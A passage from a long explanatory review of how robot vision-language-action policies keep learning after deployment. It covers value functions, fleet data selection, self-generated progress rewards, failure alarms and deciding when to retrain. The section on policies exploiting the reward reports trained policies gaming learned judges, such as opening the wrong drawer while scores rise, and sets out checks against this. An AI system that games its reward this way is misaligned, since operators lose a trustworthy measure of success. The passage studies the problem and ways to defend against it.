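where r is the reward during a stretch of H steps, s′ is the situation afterwards, and γ discounts later rewards. V(s′) is a distribution: the range of values that Q gives to the actions recorded in situations like s′. The target uses one quantile τ of that distribution. Wang and colleagues call this Distributional Implicit Value Learning (DIVL).

For example, suppose the pool holds five actions from similar situations, with values 0, 0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9. Their average is 0.5, but their 0.52 quantile is 0.8, which reflects what the robot can achieve by repeating its better actions. Their 0.4 quantile is 0. DIVL lowers τ when the distribution is spread out, so the estimate is more cautious when the outcome is uncertain. DIVL also avoids the usual risk of taking a maximum over all possible actions, many of which the robot has never tried, because it considers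 only recorded actions.

Wang and colleagues say this preserves rare successes that an average would blur. Their settings fit that explanation only partly. In offline training, τ averaged 0.52, close to the median, and a success reached by one attempt in ten wouldn't affect the median. DIVL still scored higher on the long tasks, at 0.91 compared with 0.78 for an ordinary averaged value function.

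The other component, Q-learning with Adjoint Matching (QAM), uses the critic's estimates to improve the action expert's movements. The gradient of Q with respect to the action shows which small change to a movement would raise its estimated value. QAM uses this gradient to compute a separate target for each of the action expert's refinement steps, and the action expert learns to match these targets. This avoids sending the gradient back through all the refinement steps, which is slow and unstable. Training on these targets moves the policy toward one proportional to π_β(a | s)·exp(Q(s, a)/λ), where π_β is a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. A larger λ keeps the new policy closer to that copy.

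| Method | Grocery tasks | Long tasks | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| HG-DAgger (imitates successes and corrections) | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| RECAP, as reimplemented for this test | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Learning while Deploying, offline stage | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Learning while Deploying, after four hours | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The often-quoted 95% average combines ordinary success rates on the grocery tasks with graded scores on the long tasks, where trained evaluators gave each sub-step 1, 0.5 or 0 points. A success that was imperfect or needed one retry earned 0.5. A robot that completes seven of eight steps and fails the last scores 0.875. The comparison between methods is still fair, but a score of 0.91 doesn't mean that the robot made 91% of the drinks correctly. Wang and colleagues also state that the method doesn't model safety,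 so an action that leads to success earns its reward even if it was risky.

### Why copying successes is not enough

Both methods need a value function, which is difficult to train. A simpler approach is to fine-tune only on successful attempts. *Learning from Fleet Experience* tests this on phone packaging, in which a two-armed robot puts five items into a box and closes it. The policy began with a 79.2% success rate. After 16 robots collected more data and the policy was trained on a uniform sample of their successes, the rate fell to 64.2%. A likely reason is that a policy's successes mostly repeat what it can already do and contain few examples of the moments where it usually fails.

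Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL*, found much the same weakness in simulation. Their method, Probe, Learn, Distill, deliberately produces the missing examples. It freezes the VLA and, for each task, trains a small policy that adds a correction to the VLA's action, as Dejavu's correction network does. Unlike Dejavu, it trains this policy directly on task success and later removes it. A limit on the size of the correction keeps early exploration close to what the VLA would do on its own. Half of each training batch comes from the VLA's earlier successes and half from new experience.

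Once the corrector works reliably, the system uses it to generate demonstrations. The VLA runs alone for a random number of steps, and then the corrector takes over and finishes the task. The recordings therefore start in the kinds of trouble this VLA gets into and show how to recover. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on these recordings then transfers the skill to the VLA.

A real-robot test shows why the random start matters. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on 200 successful recordings from each of three sources and tested it on picking up a cube 30 times:

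- human demonstrations: 10 successes
- recordings from another reinforcement-learning method: 16 successes
- Probe, Learn, Distill: 30 successes

The weaker policies often pushed the cube into a corner, where the gripper got stuck. Neither the people nor the other learned policy had visited that corner, so their recordings didn't show how to get out of it. On a peg-insertion task, all three versions scored 30 out of 30, so the choice of data made no visible difference there.

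On three LIBERO task sets, the method raised OpenVLA from 91.8% to 99.2% and π0 from 93.4% to 97.2%. The headline gain of over 50% in SimplerEnv comes from one task, picking up a carrot, and the average gain over four tasks was about 25 points. Human demonstrations worked better for teaching π0 to combine short skills into long tasks. Xiao and colleagues suspect that recordings close to the VLA's own behaviour also cause less forgetting.

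### Using failures to choose which successes to copy

Collective Experience Learning, the method behind *Learning from Fleet Experience*, copies only successful movements and uses failures to decide which of these to copy most often. It doesn't use the corrector or the value function. People first prepare the policy (π0 in the experiments) with demonstrations and corrections, then only label each outcome and reset the scene.

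When an attempt fails, the system takes the last three seconds or so before the failure, leaving out the final third of a second. It describes each frame by its image features and the robot's joint positions. It then searches the fleet's successful attempts for stretches that look similar, allowing for differences in speed, and keeps the ten best matches with an extra second on either side. Movements in those stretches get a higher priority w:

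w_new = ρ·w_old + overlap

The overlap is the share of the movement that falls inside a matched stretch, and ρ = 0.88 makes older failures count for less. The training process samples movements in proportion to w. If several arms miss the mug in the same way, the policy trains on many examples of arms that succeeded at that point in the task. These examples can come from robots other than the ones that failed. ROBO-COP, another deployment-learning system, selects its data skill by skill.

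The experiments used up to 96 AgiBot G2 robots. Each final policy got 120 trials on two robots that had contributed no training data:

| Task | Robots | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flower arrangement | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Phone charging | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Stool assembly | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Phone packaging | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |

The choice of successes made a large difference. With 16 robots packaging phones, the full method reached 86.7%, compared with 64.2% when training sampled successes evenly. Leaving out the extra second on either side of each match lowered the result to 57.5%, which suggests the policy needs to learn how to enter and leave the difficult moment as well as get through it.

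Fleet size matters even more for someone with a single arm. With eight robots, training made the policy worse at both stool assembly and phone packaging, possibly because a small fleet doesn't collect enough varied successes to match its failures. Each robot worked for the same time whatever the fleet size, so larger fleets also collected more data. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether one arm could get the same benefit as a larger fleet by collecting data for much longer.

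The method scored 11.5 points higher on average than the experimenters' own version of RECAP, which reached only 75.0% on phone packaging. This comparison may underrate RECAP, because the experimenters ran only one round of it, and Amin and colleagues saw throughput fall after the first round of box assembly.

Running so many robots requires handling frequent faults. During the 96-robot day, a fault occurred every 22 minutes on average, and faults affected 22 robots. The system restarted each affected robot separately while the others kept working, and only 1.3% of robot time was lost to faults.

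### Training without anyone to label

All these methods still need some reliable signal of success, and on real robots it usually comes from a person. EVOLVE-VLA replaces it with a progress estimate. Bai and colleagues used VLAC, a model that takes two images and the instruction and outputs a number c between −100 and 100 for how much the later image advances the task. Comparing the last image with the first worked poorly on long tasks, so they compare each image with a recent one, saved every 64 steps, and combine the results:

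v_i = v_{i−1} + (100 − v_{i−1})·c_i / 100

The running total v starts at 0 and approaches 100 as the task nears completion. If the model outputs 40, 50 and −20 at three successive checks, v goes from 0 to 40, then 70, then 64. This rule prevents one bad estimate from erasing all earlier progress, but it also means that a real accident near the end lowers the total only slightly. At v = 90, an estimate of −50 lowers the total only to 85, even if the arm has just knocked the mug over.

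The reward is the final v divided by 100. The policy attempts the same task several times, and training makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely. Attempts are short at first and become longer in stages, so the policy learns the beginning of a task before it learns the whole task.

On LIBERO, the average success rate of an OpenVLA-OFT variant rose from 89.2% to 95.8%. For a policy that had seen only one demonstration per task, it rose from 43.6% to 61.3%. Bai and colleagues also took a policy trained only on the LIBERO-Long tasks and let it practise the Object tasks, where it had never succeeded. It reached 20.8% without any demonstrations of these tasks, whereas a single demonstration of each gave 40.1%.

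These gains are surprising because the estimator is very bad at recognizing success. On a set of 100 successes and 100 failures, its F-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both false passes and missed successes, was 0.04 at first and 0.20 with the improved method. A likely explanation is that training compares attempts at the same task with each other, so the estimates only need to rank them roughly, without an accurate pass mark. Another of the paper's results fits this explanation. Turning the estimate into a yes-or-no reward raised success on LIBERO-Long only from 85.8% to 87.7%. Success rose to 91.3% with gradual rewards and to 94.4% with attempts of increasing length.

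All of this happened in simulation, where repeating an attempt from the same starting point takes almost no effort. *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the training also needs too much computation for a robot at work. A more cautious approach uses the same estimator to select experience for a memory and leaves the weights unchanged. *Retrieve-then-Steer* (2026) did this with VLAC and found that a small, clean memory of successes worked better than a large, noisy one.

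### When the policy exploits the reward

Training pushes the policy towards whatever earns a high reward, including behaviour that the judge scores too highly. Bai and colleagues observed a mild case, in which some trained policies brought the scene very close to the goal and earned nearly full progress scores without completing the task. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) trained a policy to assemble a nut using only the scores of a vision-language judge. The predicted reward rose throughout training, but the policy never solved the task because the judge kept marking unfinished attempts as successful.

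An operator who checked the robot occasionally would notice a complete failure like that. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, describe a case that is much harder to spot. They trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using scores from Robometer, a published reward model. Task success rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but the share of attempts in which the arm opened the upper drawer instead also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When they trained the same policy on the simulator's own record of success, task success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed.

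The usual test of a judge is how often it scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Robometer did so 85% of the time, which hid the problem because most of the failures achieved very little and were easy to recognize. When the failures were all wrong-drawer attempts, it scored the success higher only 54% of the time, where chance is 50%. Robometer could recognize a drawer being opened but could barely tell whether it was the one named in the instruction. Many VLAs have the same weakness, as LIBERO-Plus showed with the soup and the tomato sauce.

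It may seem odd that training increased wrong-drawer failures even though successes scored slightly higher. The explanation lies in what each outcome competes with. Training with a limit on how far the policy may move from its starting point ideally leads to

π_new(attempt) ∝ π_old(attempt) · exp(reward / β)

where a smaller β allows larger changes. Under gentle training, an outcome becomes more common whenever its average reward exceeds the average over the attempts it can replace. Here, successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61, and all attempts together 0.32. The remaining failures must then have averaged about 0.18.

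In a rough calculation where every attempt gets the average reward of its kind and 1/β = 2, successes rise from 17% to 30% of attempts, wrong-drawer failures rise from 14% to 23%, and other failures fall from 69% to 47%. In the training runs, successes ended at about 27% and wrong-drawer failures at 25%. Much of the improvement came from turning useless attempts into purposeful ones, which were often aimed at the wrong drawer.

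The same problem appeared with a second reward model and also on a real arm. Over 120 trials per condition, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training on Robometer's scores in simulation, while success rose from 10.8% to 17.5%. These experiments used small, single-task policies. A large VLA may behave differently, but the argument depends on the scores and the mix of attempts rather than on the network.

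### What shows up in the logs, and what helps

In the kitchen, the log might show the judge's average score rising while staff retype requests as often as before. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studied multimodal language models, tracks the gap between the reward and an independent measure of success, and counts failures that have begun to earn a reward. These measures would catch the nut-assembly case. Catching the drawer case requires sorting failures by kind, because overall success did improve. If the judge also decides when an attempt is over, unusually early endings are another warning sign. On a set of drawer attempts, Robometer's success test would have stopped 89% of the wrong-drawer failures but only 73% of the successes.

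RECAP, Learning while Deploying and Collective Experience Learning avoid the worst of this by basing their rewards on recorded outcomes. In RECAP and Collective Experience Learning, people label those outcomes. RECAP's value function can still misjudge individual movements, but each new round adds labelled attempts to its training data. Other common precautions are only partly effective. Luo and colleagues found that wrong-drawer failures increased steadily as the policy moved away from its starting point, so keeping the policy close to that point only slows the increase. EVOLVE-VLA's averaging reduces random errors, but it can't remove a consistent preference for the wrong object.

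Testing the judge alone isn't enough either. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) makes this point about language models, where training can reinforce a flaw only if the judge rewards it and the policy produces it. Among 174,760 responses from one untrained model, only 19 matched any of 14 known cheating patterns. The drawer policy was at much greater risk, because about one in seven of its initial attempts went to the wrong drawer.

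Luo and colleagues therefore propose a check in which someone records between 120 and 512 attempts by the current policy, sorts them into successes, wrong-object failures and other failures, and scores them all with the judge. If wrong-object failures score above the average of the attempts they could replace, training on that judge will probably make them more common. The prediction was correct in all nine of their studies, and they made it before training in seven. Wrong-cube stacks rose from 20% to 69% in one cube-stacking arrangement that the check flagged, and disappeared in two that it passed.

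They also corrected the reward. After each simulated attempt, the system puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back in its original place, re-renders the images, and scores the new ones. An arm that opened the wrong drawer then appears to have done nothing. In the flagged stacking arrangement, this eliminated wrong-cube stacks and raised success from 19% to 82%. A simpler rule, which cancelled the reward whenever any other object moved, failed on the drawer task because successful attempts often nudged neighbouring drawers.

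The kitchen operator has no simulator to rearrange, but can still run the check. At thirty requests a day, 120 attempts take four days to collect, and one person can sort the videos by hand. If the judge gives high scores to attempts in which the arm put a glass instead of a mug on the tray, the operator should use human labels for training, at least when several similar objects are on the counter.

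## Deciding when to train and when to wait

The kitchen operator now has several hundred sorted attempts and could start a training run tonight. Training might make the arm better at grasping mugs, or worse at something it used to do well. Waiting another week would bring more data, but the arm would keep missing mugs. Researchers have tried updating the weights during a task, between tasks, on a fixed schedule, and only when some signal suggests that training will help.

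### Changing the policy in the middle of an attempt

TT-VLA, the method in *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, updates the policy many times before the arm finishes a single task. At each step, the progress model that EVOLVE-VLA also uses estimates how much of the task is complete, as a number p between 0 and 1. The reward is the change since the previous step:

r_t = p_t − p_{t−1}

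Every eight steps, training adjusts a set of LoRA matrices so that actions with positive rewards become more likely and actions with negative rewards less likely. It also limits how far each update can move the policy. In one real-robot trial, the arm picked up a banana and then began to carry it away from the plate. The progress estimate fell, the policy changed, and the arm turned back and finished the task.

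RECAP and similar methods compare rewards with the predictions of a value function. TT-VLA has none, partly because a single attempt provides too little data to train one. A perfect value function would also cancel the reward. If V is the share of the task that remains, 1 − p, the advantage of a step is

(p_t − p_{t−1}) + (1 − p_t) − (1 − p_{t−1}) = 0

and the policy has nothing to learn from. Using the reward alone avoids this but makes the method short-sighted. If the arm backs away from a mug to get a better angle, the progress estimate may drop and training will discourage the move, even if the next grasp would have worked.

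The gains are small but consistent. In simulation, OpenVLA's success rose from 36.4% to 39.8% when starting positions changed, from 39.8% to 41.9% when the scene looked different, and from 38.6% to 41.5% with new objects and wordings. One of the larger gains, from 36.3% to 42.9%, came when the simulator moved the object during the attempt, where reacting immediately should help most. Each task had 240 trials, so most of the individual gains are small enough to be noise, but success didn't fall for any of the four models on any of the 15 tasks. Updating every eight steps gave the best results, though the evidence for that exact number is weak. On an unfamiliar table, success was 57.1% with eight steps, 54.1% with one and 55.4% with sixteen.

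TT-VLA reloads the original weights at the start of every attempt. This confines a bad update to one task, but the kitchen arm would have to adapt to the new lamps again on every request. The method needs a policy that gives a probability for each action, as OpenVLA does, so it doesn't work directly with π0's action expert. Nobody can review an update before the arm moves. The paper lists damage and injury among the risks, and recommends human oversight and limits on the robot's actions.

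*TTT-VLA* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adjusts only a latent prompt, a small block of numbers that the policy reads alongside the instruction. It trains the prompt by predicting the position of the robot's own hand, which needs no labels. When the prompt was updated during attempts, it became unstable and tended to collapse, so the method collects data in the new surroundings first and updates the prompt afterwards. This raised success on four simulated tasks from 63.5% to 67.4%.

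*VANE* (Ji, Xia and colleagues, 2026) updates its prompt during the attempt, but first tests each change on a copy that doesn't control the robot. It compares how well the model predicts the next camera images with the old and new prompts, and switches only if the new prompt improves most predictions without making them worse overall. *VANE* scored 3.2 points higher than the simpler prompt training it builds on. *Test-Time Training for Visual Foresight Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) limits which steps can trigger an update. It ranks steps within each attempt, because a fixed cutoff would skip most steps in difficult attempts.

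### Training between tasks or on a schedule

If the weights change between tasks, improvements can accumulate. In *RoboPocket* (2026), a person points a phone at the scene, looks at the movement the policy would make, and records a correction where it seems wrong. Whenever corrections arrive, a server fine-tunes the policy on a mixture of new and original data, and the phone's next query uses the latest version. The person can find weak spots without waiting for a robot to fail, but has to be present for the learning to continue.

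Frequent updates complicate the training data. *Physical AI* (2026) describes policy lag, where training uses attempts from a version no longer in service, and recommends recording the policy version with every attempt. It also cites RLinf-USER, a system in which sending out new weights more often didn't always improve learning, partly because each update changed the data the robots collected next. Nguyen and colleagues' formula for a robot's lifetime performance subtracts a penalty for changing its policy or body faster than anyone can verify the changes.

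A fixed schedule, such as every night or every 30 attempts, is the easiest to organize. Training can run while the kitchen is closed, and the operator knows when to expect a new version. But training then runs even when the arm doesn't need it or the latest attempts contain nothing useful. A trigger can be based on both conditions, but it makes the system more complex.

| When the weights change | Data | Computation | Supervision |
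|---|---|---|---|
| During an attempt, as in TT-VLA | the attempt in progress | a progress estimate at every step and an update every eight steps, while the robot works | none |
| Between tasks, as in RoboPocket | each new correction | a training server that keeps running | a person to record corrections |
| On a schedule | whatever the last interval produced | one training run per interval, useful or not | success labels from people or models |
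| When a trigger fires, as in ROBO-COP | at least 30 attempts with a usable skill | fewer training runs, plus a controller and a test of each new version | success labels, plus evidence about which skill is failing |

### Alarms that could start a training run

The obvious trigger for training is an alarm that goes off when conditions change or attempts begin to fail. *RAPT* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for a Unitree G1 humanoid. A small network learns from simulation what normal joint and motion readings look like. Fifty times a second, it uses recent readings to predict an expected value and spread for each current reading, then scores how improbable the actual reading is. The alarm goes off if any one score exceeds its highest value during calibration by five standard deviations, or if the average of all scores exceeds its own highest value by three. Separate scores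 help because a fault often affects a single joint, and an average over the whole body can hide it.

Three one-minute runs of normal operation were enough to calibrate RAPT's alarm on the real robot. It then caught 56 of 63 abnormal runs, including collisions, extra loads and motor failures, with one false alarm in 15 normal runs. At the kitchen's thirty requests a day, that rate would mean about two false alarms a day, too many to start training each time. RAPT instead stops the robot safely, lets it fall in a controlled way or runs a recovery movement. A language model then receives a camera image and the readings that contributed most to the alarm, and suggests possible causes. The right cause was among its first three suggestions in all 16 failures tested. Knowing the cause helps in deciding whether to train, since a damaged motor needs a repair instead. However, the alarm does not monitor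 the room, so it would probably miss the kitchen's new lamps unless they also made the arm move strangely.

FLOAT, the failure detector developed in *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025), does use the cameras. It compares the attempt so far with each expert demonstration using optimal transport. This method gives every frame in a recording equal weight and matches the frames of the two recordings so that the total difference between their image features is as small as possible. The FLOAT index is this total for the closest demonstration. Yu and colleagues set the alarm threshold from the indices of successful attempts and adjust it after missed failures and false alarms.

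When the alarm goes off, the robot joins a queue for human help, so one operator can look after several robots. The robot first goes back to where it was when the index was last at or below a fifth of its current value, while a person puts the scene back in order. The person then takes over, and the correction becomes training data. Over three rounds of attempts with fine-tuning in between, the success rate rose by an average of 25.9%, more than four times the gain from Sirius, a system that requires constant supervision. The share of human intervention fell by 23.3 points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius.

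FLOAT averaged nearly 95% accuracy over four real tasks, where accuracy is the mean of the share of failures it caught and the share of successes it didn't flag. In a separate comparison, it reached only 80% on hanging a mug on a holder. It sometimes raised a false alarm when a grasp took unusually long, and sometimes detected a failure late. Some failures also persisted after training because the policy couldn't estimate the mug's orientation or the gripper's depth. Yu and colleagues doubt that more corrections of the same kind would fix these failures, so a correct alarm doesn't always mean that training will help.

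### When the alarm itself goes out of date

A failure monitor is trained under one set of conditions, and those conditions change too. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly a monitor loses its usefulness. Their monitor is a small network that takes a VLA's internal features as input and assigns a risk score to each moment of an attempt.

They measured its quality by AUROC, the probability that a failed attempt has a higher peak score than a successful attempt at the same task. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. Suppose two failed attempts peak at 0.8 and 0.4, and two successful ones at 0.5 and 0.3. The failed attempt has the higher peak in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Moving the alarm threshold doesn't change the AUROC, because the order of the scores stays the same.

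Jadhav and colleagues replayed 434 recorded runs of four VLAs on real SO-101 arms. They trained each monitor on one task and then switched to another task or policy version without notice. The average AUROC of the frozen monitor fell from 0.62 to 0.536, little better than chance. They then tried refitting only its last layer after every attempt, once the outcome was known. In simplified form, the new weights θ minimize

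Σ (y − θ·z)² + a·|θ − θ₀|²

where y is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, z is the output of the earlier layers, and θ₀ holds the original weights. The second term keeps the monitor close to its original behaviour until enough outcomes have arrived. This raised the AUROC after the switch to 0.656. Starting again from scratch at the exact moment of the switch gave 0.613, and retraining on all past runs after every 20 attempts gave 0.625.

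The updated and frozen monitors both scored 0.53 in the first ten runs after a switch, and the improvement appeared later, with scores of 0.71 and 0.51 in runs 21 to 30. Constant refitting also lowered the score when nothing had changed. Before the switch, the updated monitor scored 0.56 and the frozen one 0.62. All of the real-robot results come from replayed recordings, so nobody has yet shown that the method works on a robot in use.

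In these recordings, every switch also changed the policy's weights. Retraining the arm in response to an alarm may therefore make the alarm unreliable just when the kitchen operator needs to monitor the new version. The operator should allow for perhaps 20 labelled attempts before trusting the alarm again.

### How ROBO-COP decides

Before it starts training, ROBO-COP, the system in *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment*, looks for evidence that training will help. Its orchestrator, Gemini 3.8 Flash, writes short programs that combine scripted movements with calls to the policy π0.5. The system records both kinds of movement in the same format, so a grasp that began with a script and ended with the policy can become a single training example.

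After each attempt in ROBO-COP, a language model reads the program and its output, divides the attempt into skills such as "pick up the coffee cup", and judges whether each one worked. A vision-language model then checks six video frames per skill. ROBO-COP keeps a skill if the language model accepts it and the vision-language model finds success or useful progress. In one attempt, the robot failed the task but picked up a coffee cup correctly, and the pickup still became a training example. At the end of each kept movement, the system adds 15 frames in which the arm stays still, to teach the policy to stop.

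A controller then decides whether to train. It first checks three fixed rules: at least 30 attempts must contain a usable skill, at least ten of these must be new since the last training run, and each task gets at most three training runs. If all three are met, a language model reviews recent success rates, failures, the orchestrator's notes and the collected skills. It outputs either "train", with up to four skills that should improve, or "wait", with the evidence that would change the decision. According to its instructions, training is wasteful if the orchestrator already succeeds efficiently or there is too little data.

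Training starts from the original π0.5 and uses all the skills collected so far. The result is a candidate, which has to prove itself against the incumbent, the version in service. For up to 25 trials, the orchestrator tries the candidate first on the relevant skills and falls back on the incumbent or a script if it fails. To replace the incumbent, the candidate must satisfy

success(W) ≥ b − 0.1

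r_c(s) ≥ r_i(s) − 0.1, for every skill s from earlier updates

Here success(W) is the task success rate during the test window W, and b is the incumbent's rate over up to 30 recent trials. The rates r_c and r_i are how often the candidate and the incumbent finish a skill. The second condition protects skills that earlier updates improved, and applies only to skills the candidate has attempted at least five times.

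If the kitchen arm's recent success rate is 72%, a candidate would need at least 16 successes in 25 trials. If the incumbent finishes "pick up the mug" in 80% of calls and an earlier update targeted that skill, the candidate would need at least seven successes in ten trials of it.

These conditions are lenient. A candidate that is truly ten points worse would pass the first one about half the time. The fallback can also complete a task after the candidate has failed, which makes the candidate look better than it is. ROBO-COP therefore has another language model review what the candidate itself achieved on the skills it was supposed to improve, and that model can veto the update. The system can also stop the test early if the candidate keeps failing. If fewer than five trials involve the candidate, the system discards the candidate for lack of evidence.

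Finally, after a candidate passes or fails, ROBO-COP marks all advice in its notes against using the policy as unverified, so that later attempts can test it again. Otherwise, old advice to grasp red blocks with a script, for instance, would keep the orchestrator from ever trying the new policy on them. This step is necessary even after a rejection, because the orchestrator has been writing notes about the candidate's mistakes and might otherwise attribute them to the incumbent.

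### What the controller and the test achieved

The experiments used ten simulated tasks, with 100 learning trials and 50 held-out trials each. One comparison system had the same orchestrator and notes but a frozen policy. Another trained after every 30 trials and put each new version straight into service. Held-out success, in percent:

| Tasks | Frozen policy | Fixed schedule | ROBO-COP |
|---|---|---|---|
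| VLA alone is enough (3) | 89.3 | 89.3 | 80.0 |
| Scripts alone are enough (4) | 55.0 | 50.0 | 72.0 |
| Neither alone is enough (3) | 53.3 | 63.3 | 70.0 |
| All ten | 64.8 | 65.8 | 73.8 |

The fixed schedule trained 30 times and gained one point over the frozen policy. ROBO-COP trained 12 times and rejected five of the candidates. It rejected the first candidate on four tasks, and the fixed schedule did worse than the frozen policy on three of those, which suggests that the rejections prevented some losses. ROBO-COP also completed a larger share of its learning trials (73.2%, including those it used for testing) than the frozen policy (68.7%) or the fixed schedule (70.3%).

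The controller trained on seven tasks and waited on three. The frozen system succeeded in at least 80% of learning trials on the three tasks where the controller waited, and in at most 79% on the other seven. A rule to train when success is below 80% would have picked the same tasks, so the experiment doesn't show that this decision needs a language model, though the model may have helped with the timing and the choice of skills.

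The nine-point average gain is uncertain because each system learned each task only once. On the four tasks where ROBO-COP ended with the original policy, it scored 5.5 points higher than the frozen system. The two systems differed only in their notes and history on these tasks, yet the gap on one of them was 30 points, so chance differences between learning runs can evidently be large.

On the six tasks where ROBO-COP adopted an update, it scored an average of 11.3 points higher than the frozen system. It did better on three of them, by 54, 32 and 20 points, and worse on the other three, by 6, 14 and 18. The 54-point gain came from sorting blocks, where the frozen system fell from 61% during learning to 6% in the held-out trials. Without that task, the average gain would be under three points. An arm that already works well has less room to improve after an update than to get worse. Two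 of the three losses were on tasks that the VLA could handle alone, and they explain why ROBO-COP scored 80.0% on those tasks while the frozen system scored 89.3%.

The physical tests covered three tasks, with 50 learning trials, a ten-trial test window and 20 held-out trials each:

| Task | Decision | Frozen policy | ROBO-COP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup and tape | trained, then rejected | 40% | 40% |
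| Pot with a lid | trained, then adopted | 35% | 70% |
| Mustard and carrots | waited | 40% | 40% |
| Average | | 38.3% | 50.0% |

The whole gain comes from the pot, where success rose from 7 to 14 out of 20. If the two systems were equally good, a difference at least that large would occur about 6% of the time. The experimenters also forced a training run on the mustard task and skipped the test. Success was 4 out of 20, half the rate of the system that waited. This supports the controller's choice to wait over the 80% rule, which would have triggered training, but 20 trials are too few to confirm this.

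### Putting a number on the decision

A rough calculation can show when a training run is worth its cost. Let p be the chance that the candidate is good, g the gain in success rate if it is, and d the loss if it is bad. Let N be the number of trials left, W the length of the test window, and C the cost of training, measured in lost successes. If the operator tests the candidate and withdraws a bad one after W trials, the expected gain in successes is

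p·g·N − (1 − p)·d·W − C

Without a test, a bad candidate stays in service for all N trials:

p·g·N − (1 − p)·d·N − C

ROBO-COP adopted seven of its 12 candidates, so p can be set at 7/12. The average gain on tasks with an adopted update gives g = 0.113. With 70 trials left after the first 30, a window of 25 and an assumed loss of d = 0.10:

- with a test: 4.6 − 1.0 = about 3.6 successes, minus C
- without a test: 4.6 − 2.9 = about 1.7 successes, minus C

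The formula assumes that the test is always correct. A real test sometimes passes a bad candidate or rejects a good one, so the advantage of testing is smaller. The value of g is also too high, because it includes whatever the notes contributed. Subtracting the 5.5 points that ROBO-COP gained without a new policy lowers g to 0.058. The tested update then gains about 1.3 successes before subtracting C, and the untested one loses about half a success.

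The same formula can be used to decide whether to wait. With the original figures, waiting another ten trials leaves 60 in which to benefit, so the delay is worthwhile only if the extra data raise p from 58% to at least 65%. Such an increase is plausible when the log contains just a few examples of the failing skill, but much less so when it already contains hundreds.

How many successes the kitchen arm loses to training depends mostly on the time of day. A half-day pause means about 15 missed requests, or 11 successes at the current 72% success rate, which is more than the whole expected gain over 70 trials. Overnight training avoids that loss. The arm will also handle far more than 70 requests. Over three months, or about 2,700 requests, the same assumptions give a gain of roughly 177 successes with a test and 65 without one. Gains of this size easily justify a day spent testing the new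 version, and a few more days collecting grasps if the log has too few. If the office were closing at the end of the week, the operator would do better not to retrain the arm.

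## Finding which module a change in conditions affects

The office is staying open, so the kitchen operator decides to retrain the arm overnight. Training all 7 billion weights on a few dozen recordings could disturb skills that still work. If the new lamps mainly affect the vision encoder, training only that module might be enough. The idea of choosing which part to train based on the kind of change comes from research on image classifiers.

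### Surgical fine-tuning

Engineers who adapted a classifier to new images often retrained only its last few layers, to preserve the general features in the earlier ones. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, trained one block of layers at a time and kept the others fixed, which they called surgical fine-tuning. The best block depended on what had changed:

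- for blurred or noisy images, the first block
- for new varieties of a known category, such as unfamiliar vegetables, a middle block
- for the same images with different correct labels, the last layer

On blurred and noisy images, training the best block gave 82.8% accuracy, compared with 79.9% for training every layer. When all the labels had changed, the accuracies were 93.8% and 85.9%.

A two-layer network shows why the place matters. Suppose the network computes

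y = v·φ(Bx)

where x is the image, B and v are the weights of the two layers, and φ replaces negative numbers with zero. If a change in lighting turns every image x into Ax, and A is invertible, the first layer can undo the change by replacing B with BA⁻¹, because BA⁻¹Ax = Bx. Retraining v alone may fail, since φ may already have discarded information that v needs. Now suppose the images stay the same but every correct answer changes sign. Replacing v with −v solves this at once. If all the numbers in v are positive, no choice of B can help, because the output can never be negative.

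Training fewer layers helps mostly when there is little data. If every layer can change, a network trained on a thousand images may fit them by altering layers that were already right. The advantage over full training shrank as Lee and colleagues added images. It was largest in a test without labels, where a classifier kept adapting to one corrupted image after another. Accuracy fell to 1.8% when all layers could change, but rose from 46.5% to 49.0% when only the first block could.

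Lee and colleagues also damaged a network by adding random noise to the weights of one block. After damage to the first block, retraining that block restored accuracy to 92.5%, while retraining the last layer reached only 33.7%. After damage to the last layer, retraining the block before it worked as well as retraining the last layer itself (92.0% and 91.8%). Retraining one part of a network can therefore fix a problem that started in another part.

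Trying every block takes one training run per block. To avoid this, Lee and colleagues used the gradient, which shows how strongly the error responds to small changes in each weight. They trained layers faster if their gradient was large relative to their weights. This did at least as well as training everything equally but worse than training the best single block, for instance 87.7% compared with 93.8% on the changed labels. Pasichnyk (2026), in *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule*, tested gradients more completely on a small classifier by retraining all 35 possible sets of three out of seven layer groups. The set with the largest gradients ranked 11th. The groups with the smallest gradients were reliably the most harmful to retrain, so gradients may be more useful for deciding which parts not to retrain than for finding the best part to train.

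### How far each module moves

Syed and colleagues applied this idea to VLAs. They trained one module at a time on 20 demonstrations per task from the changed environment and measured how far its weights had moved. They define the adaptation cost of a module r as

ρ(r) = ‖θ*_r − θ_r‖ / ‖θ_r‖

θ_r is the list of the module's original weights, θ*_r is the same list after training, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a list, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the original weights have length 50 and the change from training has length 1, the relative change is 1/50, or 0.02. Dividing by the original length makes large and small modules comparable.

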